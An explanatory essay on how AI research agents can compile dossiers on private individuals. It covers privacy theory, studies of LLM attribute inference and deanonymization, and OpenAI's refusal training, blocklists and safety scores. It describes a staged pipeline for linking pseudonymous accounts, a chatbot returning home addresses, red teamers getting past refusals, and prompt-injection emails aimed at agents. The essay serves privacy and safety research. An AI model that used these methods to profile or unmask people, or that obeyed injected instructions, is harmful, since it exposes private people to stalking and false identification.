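# Agentic doxxing: how AI research agents can compile dossiers on private individuals

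## Why joining scattered public facts can harm a person

Agentic doxxing is the use of an AI research agent to collect scattered facts about a private individual and join them into one profile. A research agent is a language model that plans a task, searches and reads web pages over many steps, and writes a report. A private individual is someone with no public role that would justify general interest in their life. Every fact in the profile may come from an open web page, and most may be dull, but the worry is what a reader can learn and do with the facts together.

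OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives an early description of the problem. It sets out the risks, tests and safeguards of deep research, an agent that takes a user's question, searches the web, reads text, images and PDFs, changes course when it finds something unexpected, and returns a report with citations. OpenAI trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and favours whatever scored well. The tasks involved browsing and ranged from finding one checkable fact to writing open-ended reports. The skills that help someone study a market or a protein also work when the question is about a person.

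OpenAI warned that personal information scattered online, including addresses, phone numbers, interests, past activities, family and relationships, may give an "unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life when combined. A single item may reveal little. Most of this information was online before deep research existed, so OpenAI attributed the new risk to how easy it becomes to assemble and what people might do with the result. It paired the warning with refusal training and a blocklist.

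The term "agentic doxxing" is loose. Doxxing means publishing someone's identifying or private details without consent, usually to expose or harm them. A research agent normally publishes nothing. It gives a dossier, a profile of one person drawn from several sources, to the user who asked for it. If the dossier is later published, a person usually publishes it. A dossier can also do harm without being published, for example when a stalker keeps it for his own use.

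Compiling a dossier also differs from attribute inference, which is deducing a trait such as age, city or income from text or behaviour that does not state it, and from re-identification, which is linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account or record to a real person. Someone compiling a dossier typically starts with a name and looks for facts that somebody has stated outright. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of privacy incidents, where the model acts as an "inference engine" when it deduces a trait and as a "search engine" when it gathers exact ones. In practice the two overlap, because several stated facts together often support a deduction that none of them would support alone.

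### Aggregation, contextual integrity and practical obscurity

Joan, an invented example, is a receptionist at a dental practice whose website shows her full name, her photograph and the days she works. Her gym posts a picture of its Tuesday evening class and names the regulars, including her. A primary school newsletter thanks her and her son for running a stall. An aunt's obituary lists the surviving relatives and the towns they live in. Nobody did anything wrong by posting this, and Joan may have agreed to all of it. But if she has left a man and moved away from him, the pages together give him most of what he needs to find her: where she is on most weekdays, which evening she is out, where her child goes to school, and where she might go if she had to leave home in a hurry.

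Aggregation means joining separate facts about a person so that together they reveal more than each does alone. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2006) classifies it as a distinct privacy harm. He lists it under information processing, separate from collection and dissemination, so in his scheme the harm can arise even if nobody has pried or leaked anything. A summary of the article by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, also titled *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, quotes his definition, in which "the whole becomes greater than the parts" because analysis of the combined data can reveal facts the person did not expect anyone to know. In Joan's case the new fact is her timetable, which appears on none of the pages.

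Solove distinguished aggregation from identification, which links data to an actual person. A database can hold a detailed profile that hardly affects someone's daily life, while a society with many checkpoints might identify people constantly but collect little other information about them. A dossier on Joan combines a detailed profile with a link to her.

In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1998) argued that a person can be wronged before anyone learns anything new. People share information under the norms of a setting. Patients describe symptoms to doctors and borrowers disclose their finances to loan officers, and neither expects the details to turn up elsewhere. Nissenbaum called respect for such norms contextual integrity. In her view, privacy suffers when information leaves the setting whose norms governed its sharing, even if the information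 is neither intimate nor sensitive. The theory's later form, as Mireshghallah and Li summarise it, describes a flow of information by its sender, subject, recipient, type and the terms on which it is shared. Joan's school newsletter went to parents who might meet her at the stall. If the recipient were a hostile stranger instead, the flow would breach the norm even though nothing else had changed.

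The page on Joan's employer's site is a harder case, because the practice posted it for strangers to read. A patient who checks which days she works breaks no norm. The objection has to be that the stranger used the page in a different context, and judging that requires knowing what the norms of a staff page are and who sets them. Nissenbaum conceded that she had no ready theory of this. She also saw that if the norms were mere convention, people might get used to surveillance and the objection would no longer hold. She answered that some of the norms protect something of independent value. Following the philosopher James Rachels, she argued that people keep different relationships partly by controlling who knows what about them, and that this control is part of their autonomy.

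The idea of practical obscurity comes from *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case about criminal records. A CBS correspondent and a press freedom group had asked the FBI for any matters of public record in one man's "rap sheet", a summary of his arrests, charges and convictions. The FBI held such files on more than 24 million people. The requesters argued that the man had almost no privacy interest in the compilation because the events were already public. The Court called this a "cramped notion of personal privacy". It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by diligently searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. It noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events were on public record.

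The ruling is narrower than the phrase suggests. The justices were interpreting an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies must release, and they said in a footnote that privacy under that statute is a separate question from privacy under tort law or the Constitution. The decision does not forbid a private person to visit the courthouses or to use a program to collect the records. It has also made reporting harder. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost the case, has complained of its far-reaching effects. It cites a clemency petition that the government withheld from the Associated Press on privacy grounds, and notes that reporters can hardly prove a document sheds light on government before they have seen it.

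Still, the Court had described a protection that most people relied on without noticing. Nissenbaum illustrates it with a man going about his day. One passer-by notices his clothes, another sees him buying three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth sees him at a gay and lesbian rights march. Each observer learns only a little about him. Joan has the same protection as long as nobody collects the information on her four web pages.

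### The argument that the facts are already public

People who defend the compiling of dossiers often reply that the material was public to begin with. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Each fact about the person is accessible.
2. Therefore the whole set of facts is accessible.
3. Therefore joining them reveals nothing new and causes no new harm.

Each fact about Joan is accessible in the sense that none of the four pages requires a password. But "accessible" covers both what a determined person could eventually find and what anyone can find in a minute. Before computers, as Nissenbaum points out, someone who wanted a public record had to travel to the office that held it and copy it out, and the effort limited how many people saw it. In an earlier article on public records, Solove urged lawyers to give up the "secrecy paradigm", under which nobody has a privacy claim over anything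 in a public record, and to treat privacy as an expectation about how accessible information will be. If he is right, calling a fact accessible leaves out how much effort it takes to find, and a research agent reduces that effort.

The fact that each item is public is weak grounds for treating the whole set as public. To compile the set, somebody must identify the gym and the school, decide that the Joan in the newsletter is the Joan at the reception desk, and take each item out of the setting where it made sense. American courts have sometimes disregarded that work. Nissenbaum cites a 1992 case, *United States v. Scott*, in which tax agents had pieced together documents that a man had shredded into 5/32-inch strips and thrown out. The judges upheld the agents' conduct, comparing the shredded paper to a conversation that others might overhear. On that reasoning, the reassembled page was as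 public as the strips, although the man had shredded it so that nobody could read it. Joan did not shred anything, but the separation between the facts about her gym and her son's school protected her in a similar way.

Joining the pages can do new harm even if the whole set counts as accessible. The timetable is a new inference, and it is the part her former partner can use. The four pages implied it, but nobody could use it to find her until somebody had worked it out. The Supreme Court made the related point that if rap sheets had been freely available, nobody would have needed the Freedom of Information Act to get one. Likewise, a user who asks for a dossier presumably wants something that the scattered pages did not give him.

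A separate, stronger defence rests on liberty. In Nissenbaum's example, people who see a woman walk through town in a red sweater are free to remember it and tell others, and a rule against doing so would be an unacceptable restraint on them. Nissenbaum calls this the "knock-down" argument because of its influence on philosophers, judges and businesses. It is a good reason to be wary of laws against looking things up, which reporters and prospective tenants could reasonably object to. It gives much less support to the idea that a company must compile the facts for anyone who asks, because people are still free to look at Joan's gym's website if a developer's agent declines to profile her.

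Someone could also agree that the dossier harms Joan but deny that what she loses is privacy. A Brookings essay suggests that people talk of privacy here because it is the closest value liberal thought has articulated so far to the one they want to protect. That may be right, but whether to compile the dossier doesn't depend on what the loss is called.

### People-search sites already sell dossiers

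A better-informed critic can accept all of these objections and say that they come decades too late. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Justin Sherman (2026) describes how people-search brokers scrape and digitise public records, link them to named people and sell the result, often for a few dollars or even cents, and rarely with a serious check on the buyer. A stranger searching paper files for an address would need to know roughly where the person lives and visit a government building, but can get it from a broker with a name and perhaps an approximate age. Joan's home address may have lost its practical obscurity long before anyone built a research agent.

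Data brokers compiled dossiers before AI agents did, so agents did not invent the problem. That history is a poor defence of dossiers, though. By Sherman's account, abusive people have used brokers for decades to find, stalk, assault and even kill their victims. If that account is right, the brokers' record is evidence that joining public facts does harm. How much agents add to that harm remains an open question.

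For a home address, a chatbot may add little beyond convenience. Sherman describes a test in which the technology publication Futurism gave the chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them and current work addresses for four more. Screenshots showed a data broker credited for at least some of the home addresses, so in those cases Grok saved the user the trouble of finding the broker. The sample was small, and other chatbots refused when Sherman asked them for someone's address, so the test is too limited to generalize from Grok to the whole field.

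Agents probably add more by finding details that data brokers leave out of their listings. People-search profiles draw mainly on records, which are good sources for addresses, phone numbers and relatives. An agent that can read any page can also use loose text on small sites, such as a gym's photo caption or a line in a school newsletter. Mireshghallah and Li show a redacted example in which ChatGPT's deep research found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment embedded in a page's HTML. A pet's name can be sensitive because websites use it as a security question for recovering passwords. Mireshghallah and Li also mention transgender people's former names, which can expose those people to discrimination. They describe this evidence as anecdotal. It shows that an agent can find such details, but not how often it does.

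An agent can also tailor its search to the user's purpose. A broker sells every buyer much the same profile of Joan, whereas an agent can investigate a particular question about her, follow leads from one page to the next and explain how the facts fit together. If Joan persuades a people-search site to delete her listing, the newsletter is still online. How much these advantages matter depends on the profiles' cost and accuracy, which independent tests have begun to measure.

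### How much research there is on aggregation

Computer scientists who study privacy in AI have mostly worked on problems other than the gathering of public facts about a person. Mireshghallah and Li collected papers published between 2016 and 2025 at eight leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and security. They used GPT-4.1 to pick out the 1,322 that dealt with privacy in AI systems and sort them by the kind of incident each could help identify or prevent. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4% of these papers, exposure of users' chats for 43.6%, attribute inference for 5.8%, and leaks through a system's inputs and outputs, including those of agents, for 2.0%. Only 0.2%, or two or three papers, dealt with direct attribute aggregation, Mireshghallah and Li's term for using a model to find and gather exact facts about someone from public sources.

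The exact figure is uncertain. The model sorted papers correctly 96% of the time in a hand check of 50, and a 4% error rate across the whole collection would mean about 50 misfiled papers, many times the number in the aggregation category. Agents that search the web were also not in common use for most of the ten years, so there was less to study. But even if the true share were ten times as large, it would be only 2%, compared with 92% for training-data leakage and chat exposure combined. The count also leaves out law reviews and philosophy journals, where Solove and Nissenbaum had been writing about aggregation for years before anyone built an agent that could do it.

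## Inferring unstated traits and identifying anonymous accounts

A search for Joan starts with her name. When someone posts under a pseudonym, a searcher has no name to start from but may be able to find it using the posts. A model can infer the writer's traits from the posts, and an agent can then look for a person who has all those traits. Researchers first tested these two steps separately and have recently begun to test them together.

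### Inferring traits from text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) illustrates attribute inference with an invented post whose writer complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work, where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 named Melbourne, where this traffic manoeuvre is particularly used. Another of the paper's clues, a memory of television after school, points to an age range. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) similarly has a writer recall coming home from school and watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games. Someone aged 12 to 17 then would be 28 to 33 in 2026, the range the paper gives.

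Staab and colleagues tested how well nine models could infer personal traits from 520 public Reddit profiles, which contained 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The researchers read the profiles, labelled eight kinds of trait, including age, income and place of birth, and kept the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of. GPT-4 did best, matching the label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its top three guesses 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). The labelling took the researchers about 112 hours, and they estimated that GPT-4 was 240 times faster and cost a hundredth as much.

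The test could not have shown GPT-4 outdoing people, because its labels were the researchers' own judgements. The 85.5% figure is how often GPT-4 agreed with these careful readers, who had the advantage of seeing which forum each comment came from and using a search engine for the hardest cases. Still, the study showed that deleting obvious identifiers is a weak defence. After a commercial tool had removed places, dates, ages and organisations, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

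*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) has better labels than earlier work because its 208 Reddit users had shown their age or sex in the tags beside their usernames. Its system traces each inference to the posts behind it and was right 84.6% of the time. The simpler method from 2023, which gives a model a user's whole history at once, scored 92.1%, though it failed on seven users whose histories were too long. Both used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so current models may well do better.

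Khan and colleagues also found that the leak is concentrated in a few posts. The system cited about 3% of a typical user's posts, and those alone were enough to infer the trait 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of posts picked at random. A user who knew which posts these were could therefore remove much of the risk by editing them.

Narrow traits are harder to infer than broad ones. When *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) gave models 50 tweets per user and asked for each user's occupation, GPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse as the job categories became finer. This gives people some protection, because narrow traits are what single them out.

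### Inferring location from photographs

A photograph can reveal where someone was even if the file carries no location data. For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues took 500 pictures in California, including selfies and pictures of homes, and asked 13 models where each one was taken. They counted a guess as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (about 564 metres), the radius California's privacy law uses for sensitive location data. The reasoning models' first guesses were precise 11.6% of the time on average, about twice the rate of 268 non-experts recruited online. GPT-5 reached 22% when allowed three guesses. Pictures taken at homes were harder to place than pictures of people out in public.

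So in 2025, models could not work out an address from most photographs. *Where on Earth?* (2025) likewise found that the best models were less precise than humans at fine scales. But *GEO-Detective* (2025) reports that an agent with tools more than halved the share of photographs it answered with "unknown", and *Not Where You Think* (2026), which used 525 ordinary photographs from around the world, calls the technique "practical at scale". The 2025 accuracy figures are probably too low for today's models.

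### How a few traits narrow a crowd

Suppose an anonymous poster lives in a city of 1,000,000 people. The posts suggest that the person works in a hospital (1 resident in 50), speaks Portuguese at home (1 in 200) and cycles to work (1 in 20). If the traits are independent, meaning that having one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the number of people with all three is:

1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/200 × 1/20 = 5

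Knowing the hospital narrows the candidates to 20,000 people, adding the language narrows them to 100, and adding the bicycle narrows them to 5. None of the three facts comes close to identifying the person by itself.

The answer depends heavily on whether the traits are independent. Suppose the Portuguese trait is replaced with being a hospital nurse, which is also true of 1 resident in 200. Every hospital nurse works in a hospital, so the first trait now adds nothing. The city has 5,000 such nurses, of whom 250 cycle to work. Someone who multiplied all three fractions would still get 5 and would be far too confident.

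A wrong inference does more damage. If the poster drives to work, none of the five remaining cyclists is the right person. If each of the three inferences is right 85% of the time, roughly GPT-4's rate in 2023, and the errors are independent, all three are right only 61% of the time. Each extra trait leaves fewer candidates but adds another chance of excluding the right person.

To identify someone from inferred traits, an investigator has to find a source that connects those traits to named people, which used to take expertise or a lot of patience. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published a method for matching anonymous Netflix ratings to named film reviewers, but it needed neat tables of films, scores and dates. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with language models. Given two slightly garbled ratings and 1,000 records,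 GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the older method. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the older method, at 53.3%.

Ko and colleagues also gave a web-searching agent 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006. The researchers could corroborate 10 of the identities it proposed. They had picked those 40 histories because the searches repeatedly involved the same places, jobs or unusual interests, so the one-in-four rate does not apply to search histories in general.

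### Naming and linking accounts

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of re-identification from text. It covers three settings: naming the person behind an anonymous account, finding a known person's pseudonymous account, and linking two pseudonymous accounts that belong to the same person.

Researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and handles from summaries of the users' posts and asked an agent to find each person on the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were right, was 226 of 251, or 90%. Its recall, the share of all the identifiable people it named correctly, was 226 of 338, or 67%. Both figures are needed to judge an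 agent, because one that answers only when very sure will have high precision and low recall.

Each attempt cost $1 to $4. Recall was lower on two small Reddit samples, at 52% for 25 academics and 25% for 36 people who had discussed software careers. Lermen and colleagues suggest that career posts are less distinctive because many people wrote about generic software topics without mentioning an employer or project.

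The Anthropic Interviewer dataset, which Anthropic released in December 2025, is a harder case than the Hacker News accounts, whose users had not been hiding. It holds 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, first linked 6 of 24 of the scientists' interviews to published work. Lermen and colleagues then tried 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent proposed 11 names. The team checked these by hand and found 9 of the matches convincing, but had no answer key to confirm them. Those 9 are 27% of the scientists they tried but only 7% of the scientists in the dataset.

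Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 interviews and kept only the 43 matches (3.4%) that came up again on repeated runs. Because a model can repeat a wrong match, they also tested models on interviews where they knew the right answer. They wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. The best models named 47% to 48% of these people. When only confident answers were counted, average recall across models was 51% for professors and 6% for actors. A professor's institution, field and publications together usually fit one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

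For the other two settings, Lermen and colleagues matched accounts in stages. They used a model to condense each account's posts into a short profile, a similarity search to find the most likely candidates, a stronger model to compare them, and a confidence ranking to decide which matches to report. They searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. At 99% precision, recall was 45.1%, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method and 4.4% without the stronger model's comparison.

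Much of that gap arises because the older method was built for tables and had to work here from a checklist of employers, schools and skills. A fairer test used Reddit users' comments about films and gave both methods the same ratings extracted from them. At 99% precision, the language models linked 2.8% of users and the older method linked none. When the researchers instead split people's whole Reddit histories into two parts a year apart, the models linked about a third of users at the same precision.

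### False matches in a large pool

A method that wrongly accepts one stranger in every 100,000 as a match will almost never make that mistake among 1,000 candidates, but among 1,000,000 it will produce about ten false matches, so the right account is at best one of eleven. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell gradually, from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% at a million, though nobody has tested a pool of that size.

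In most of their tests, every person searched for was somewhere in the pool. A real searcher often has no such guarantee. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens then:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match in the pool, T is recall, M is how often the method picks the wrong candidate when a match exists, and F is how often it picks a candidate when no match exists. If 100 of 10,000 accounts have a match, T is 50%, M is zero and F is 1%, the method identifies 50 accounts correctly and 99 incorrectly. About two thirds of its identifications are therefore of the wrong person.

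Lermen and colleagues report that recall stays at about 9%, with 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. This figure is fragile because it requires the method to wrongly name someone for no more than about one unmatched account in a million, and they tested 5,000 unmatched accounts. It therefore relies on a setting that produced no false names in that test. If the method wrongly named someone for one in every 5,000 unmatched accounts, only about 4% of the names it gave would be right.

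A false match harms someone who had nothing to do with the account, and a stalker or an angry crowd may not check the match before acting on it. Wen and Li looked at cases where the right person had appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer. In 81.6% of those cases, it named another specific individual.

### From location traces to names

Re-identification doesn't require the person to have written anything. Phones produce location records, and data brokers sell them with the names removed. In the feasibility study *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (June 2026), Thees, Müller and Templ tested whether an agent could identify the people in such records. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of location points around each person's real home and workplace, if they had one. The agent could use only those points and the public web.

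It named 18 people correctly and one wrongly, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes each. The researchers had searched manually and judged 25 of the 43 to be identifiable, so recall was 72% among those and 42% overall. They compare this with a 2007 study in which John Krumm named about 5% of 172 drivers from their GPS traces.

The sample is small, and the traces were artificial. Real traces would be noisier but would also include places such as a gym or a clinic, which might help a searcher. The agent also relied on a Swiss building register, and not every country has an equivalent. Thees and colleagues did not time a human analyst on the same task, so the study shows that the agent is cheap but not how much cheaper it is than a person.

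### Does the danger extend to people who post little?

These success rates may be a poor guide to how easily someone who rarely posts can be identified. The test sets consist largely of people who were easy to find, because researchers can only mark an answer right if they already know the person's identity. Lermen and colleagues concede that this may have inflated their recall. CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* notes that the people identified had not been trying to limit what was known about them.

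Accounts are also easier to identify when more information about them is available. In the film test, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users whose two profiles shared one film and 48.1% for those whose profiles shared ten or more. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026) tested whether models can recognise an author without web access. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year, and accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data.

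But someone who posts little under a pseudonym may still have a lot of writing online under their own name. Iyyer also gave Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. It named the author from a single review 55% of the time. The reviewers had presumably published plenty under their own names, which was enough to identify them. A scientist who posts one anonymous complaint about an employer faces much the same risk.

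Other people and companies also create records about someone who posts nothing. Joan wrote none of the four pages about her. In the Swiss study, people listed in a public residential register were easier to name. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) inferred traits from the advertisements a person was shown. It got the age bracket right 41% of the time, compared with 21% for a guess based on census data, but a stranger would first need a way to see those advertisements.

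The objection is therefore right that 67% and 72% are not the chance that an agent can name an arbitrary quiet user. The 3.4% from the full set of interviews is probably a better guide to how often an agent can identify people who talk about their work without meaning to identify themselves. But that low rate is little reassurance for any particular person, since one post about an unusual job or a small research project can be enough to identify them.

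## Which requests developers refuse, and the safeguards they report

Developers have to decide which questions about people an agent should answer, because an agent that refused every question about a named person would be unable to check a surgeon's qualifications or find a plumber, as well as being unable to compile a dossier. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave, including which of these questions they should answer. OpenAI concedes that the models in its products do not yet fully match the document.

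The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to decline requests for private or sensitive details about a person, "even if the information is available somewhere online". The rule has the highest level of authority in the document, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override it. But what counts as private depends partly on context, and models should be able to give information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

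In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email. The model should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline and offer to help through official channels. A user who asks for a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas, should get one with contact details. In another example, a user who wants to propose a partnership to the employees of a company called Acme asks for everyone's email, home address, phone number, social security number and credit card details. The model should withhold the private details and suggest another way to start the conversation. OpenAI marks a flat refusal as wrong, and also an answer in which the model starts compiling the list from several sources.

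These examples fit Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity fairly well. An estate agent publishes a number so that strangers will ring it, while an Acme employee gave a home address to the payroll department for another purpose. But the examples mostly concern contact details and account numbers, which are easy to classify as private or not. None involves a profile of one private individual compiled from individually harmless facts. A model could handle every example correctly and still give Joan's former partner her timetable, unless it treated the combination of those facts as private.

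OpenAI makes an exception for material the user supplies. Someone who uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers should get it, because reformatting a file the user already has adds little risk. The model may not look up anything further or fill in missing parts. The exception makes sense for a single directory, but it is less convincing when the material is a dozen pages about one person, since combining them can do harm even if the user already has every page.

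### Purposes that a model cannot check

Many people have good reasons to look someone up. A tenant about to pay a deposit may want to know whether the landlord owns the flat and whether former tenants have sued. Those facts concern the landlord's business, much as the Plano numbers concern the estate agents' business, and a refusal would leave the tenant worse off. A sensible agent would answer those questions but decline to find the landlord's home address or the school the landlord's children attend, which would not help the tenant decide whether to pay.

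A journalist's inquiry is harder to divide up. Suppose a reporter suspects that a councillor steered a contract to a brother-in-law. The councillor is a public figure but the brother-in-law is not, and the story depends on him. If he openly owns the firm, the agent can report that. The reporter may also need his personal number to ask for comment, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows no "good cause" exception for sensitive personal data, even for research that seems legitimate. The reporter can still find the number another way, but the refusal makes extra work for someone doing a useful job.

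People also search for themselves, often to learn what a stranger could find. If the user is telling the truth, the dossier reveals nothing to anyone else, but the model usually can't confirm the user's identity. OpenAI deals with a similar problem in its rules on political persuasion, under which a model should not tailor its arguments to a user who asks to have his own mind changed. OpenAI notes that otherwise anyone could get around the policy by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. The same reasoning counts against compiling a dossier for someone who claims to be its subject.

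A stalker can easily claim to be a tenant, a reporter or the woman he is looking for. Asking why he wants the information would not help much, because he would lie about that too. OpenAI tells models never to ask about intent just to decide whether to refuse. If the intent is unclear and nothing else rules the request out, they should assume good faith. If a user reveals an illicit purpose, they should refuse, even if they would have given someone else the same information. Under this guidance, a model should refuse a man who says he wants to frighten his former wife, but it may help him if he hides that purpose.

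A developer can therefore rely more safely on the kind of information requested than on the stated purpose. The tenant and the stalker would both get the landlord's court record, and neither would get the home address. Verifying users could reduce this trade-off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that approved users in a cybersecurity programme meet fewer refusals when they do authorised defensive work. A similar scheme could let people prove who they are before searching for themselves. But they would have to hand over identity documents, and a matching name would not be enough, because other people may share it.

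### What each deep research safeguard can see

For deep research, OpenAI lists three safeguards against the misuse of personal information: training the model to refuse, a blocklist, and monitoring for abuse.

OpenAI had long trained its models to refuse requests for details such as a private person's home address. Before releasing deep research, it revised its personal-data policies and created new safety data for the agent. A trained model can process the user's request together with the pages it has retrieved, so it is well placed to detect when several ordinary facts become dangerous in combination. It cannot determine who the user is or what they will do with the answer. Its refusals can also fail. OpenAI asked outside testers to probe areas including personal information and privacy, and they got past some refusals in the categories they tested.

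The blocklist works at the system level, so it does not depend on the model's judgement. OpenAI does not describe what is on it. A list of websites could keep an agent away from a people-search broker, and a list of names could protect particular people. Because a blocklist only stops what someone has thought to list, neither would help much with Joan's gym, whose page looks like thousands of others.

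Abuse monitoring that covers more than one conversation might flag an account that asks about the same woman every week, even if each question seems innocent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. But a stalker may need only one dossier, and he may already have it by the time a reviewer notices the request. A company also cannot see what he does offline or what he asks another company's agent.

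OpenAI lists two more safeguards, output classifiers and output filters, for other disallowed content but not for privacy. This may be because privacy violations are harder to detect. Software can often recognise instructions for a weapon from the text alone, but a paragraph about a receptionist's working week looks harmless without information about who asked for it and why.

### What the deep research scores show

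OpenAI tested how well deep research followed its personal-data policies on 55 human-written prompts and 200 synthetic ones. The released version scored 0.96 out of 1 on the human-written prompts and 0.98 on the synthetic ones. A version labelled "rails free" scored 0.69 and 0.78. If the scores are the share of prompts handled correctly, the released version failed 2 human-written prompts and 4 synthetic ones, while the "rails free" version failed 17 and 44.

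That is a large improvement, but OpenAI does not define "rails free". It could mean a model without the extra safety training, a product without the blocklist, or something else, so the scores cannot show which safeguard caused the improvement.

The hand-written set is also small. The textbook formula for a confidence interval works badly this close to a perfect score (its upper limit here would be 101%), so the Wilson interval is a better choice. For a pass rate p on n prompts, its two ends are:

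(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the agent passed 53 of 55 prompts, the interval runs from about 88% to 99%, so the result is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 12%. For 196 of 200, the interval runs from about 95% to 99%. Both calculations treat the prompts as a random sample of the requests that matter. OpenAI wrote or generated them for the test, so the pass rate in real use could lie outside either interval.

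The published scores do not separate requests for a home address from requests for a profile, which are much harder to recognise. They also do not show how the agent treats users who lie about their purpose or who approach the subject gradually over a long conversation. OpenAI publishes a separate score for legitimate requests wrongly refused in tests of disallowed content in general, where deep research scored 0.86, but not for requests about people. Without that score, an agent that refused all such requests, including legitimate ones from tenants and reporters, might look very safe.

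In the same card, OpenAI treats skill at finding facts about people as a strength. On PersonQA, a set of questions covering 18 categories of facts about people, deep research scored 0.86 for accuracy, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o. Its hallucination rate was 13%, which OpenAI thought was an overestimate because some of the reference answers were out of date. Accuracy is good when the question is about a head of state, but it also makes a dossier on a private individual more useful to whoever ordered it, so refusals matter more as agents get better at research.

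### From ChatGPT agent to dots

In July 2025, OpenAI combined deep research with Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) forbids the resulting product, ChatGPT agent, from searching the web to "fetch or infer" personal details that people strongly expect to stay private. Because the rule covers inference, an agent that worked out someone's religion or state of health from their posts would break it even if no page stated the answer.

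ChatGPT agent correctly refused 98.5% of the time in a test of privacy-invasive tasks. It scored 0.996 and 0.988 on two categories of personal data in OpenAI's standard tests, which OpenAI considered too easy to distinguish between recent models. On a harder set of multi-turn conversations that drew on real use, it scored 0.932, slightly above the earlier model o3's 0.925. OpenAI designed this set to be challenging, so the failure rate of about 7% is not an estimate for everyday use. The harder set is probably a better guide than the standard tests to how the agent would respond to someone determined to find a person.

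OpenAI also checked that the agent would refuse to make important decisions about housing, jobs or credit based on highly sensitive personal data. In this reversal of the landlord case, the landlord asks an agent to choose between tenants. The agent passed all ten manual tests, which is encouraging, but ten is a very small number. For the launch, human red teamers, who try to break a product's safeguards, concentrated on biological risk and prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, text on a web page or in an email contains instructions meant to hijack the agent.

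OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published four months later, reports that both new models scored a perfect 1.000 on personal data, compared with 0.966 for the earlier GPT-5 Thinking. The test again used conversations based on challenging examples from real use. OpenAI changes its tests and grading over time, so the rise from ChatGPT agent's 0.932 may not all be real improvement.

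OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) no longer includes personal data in its table of challenging prompts, which has nine categories, including harassment, extremism and self-harm. The GPT-5.6 table, from July, has eight categories and also omits personal data. OpenAI explains there that it merged harassment with hate and renamed violence as gore, but does not mention personal data. The company may still run the test internally, and it is reasonable to retire a test that every model passes, but outsiders can no longer see whether a new model has become worse at protecting people's privacy.

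In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work and can delegate tasks to other agents. A persistent agent could turn a one-time dossier into continuing surveillance by updating it whenever something new about the person appeared online. The appendix on dots in the Astra card describes many safety tests but no separate test of whether a dot will profile a third party for its user.

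Most of the privacy tests in the appendix measure how well the agent protects its user. In one exercise, OpenAI delivered 50,000 simulated emails to dots, of which 16,600 were attacks meant to induce unauthorised actions such as disclosing private information or diverting payments. None of the attacks succeeded. Resistance to such attacks would not protect Joan, because the agent would be following instructions from its own user.

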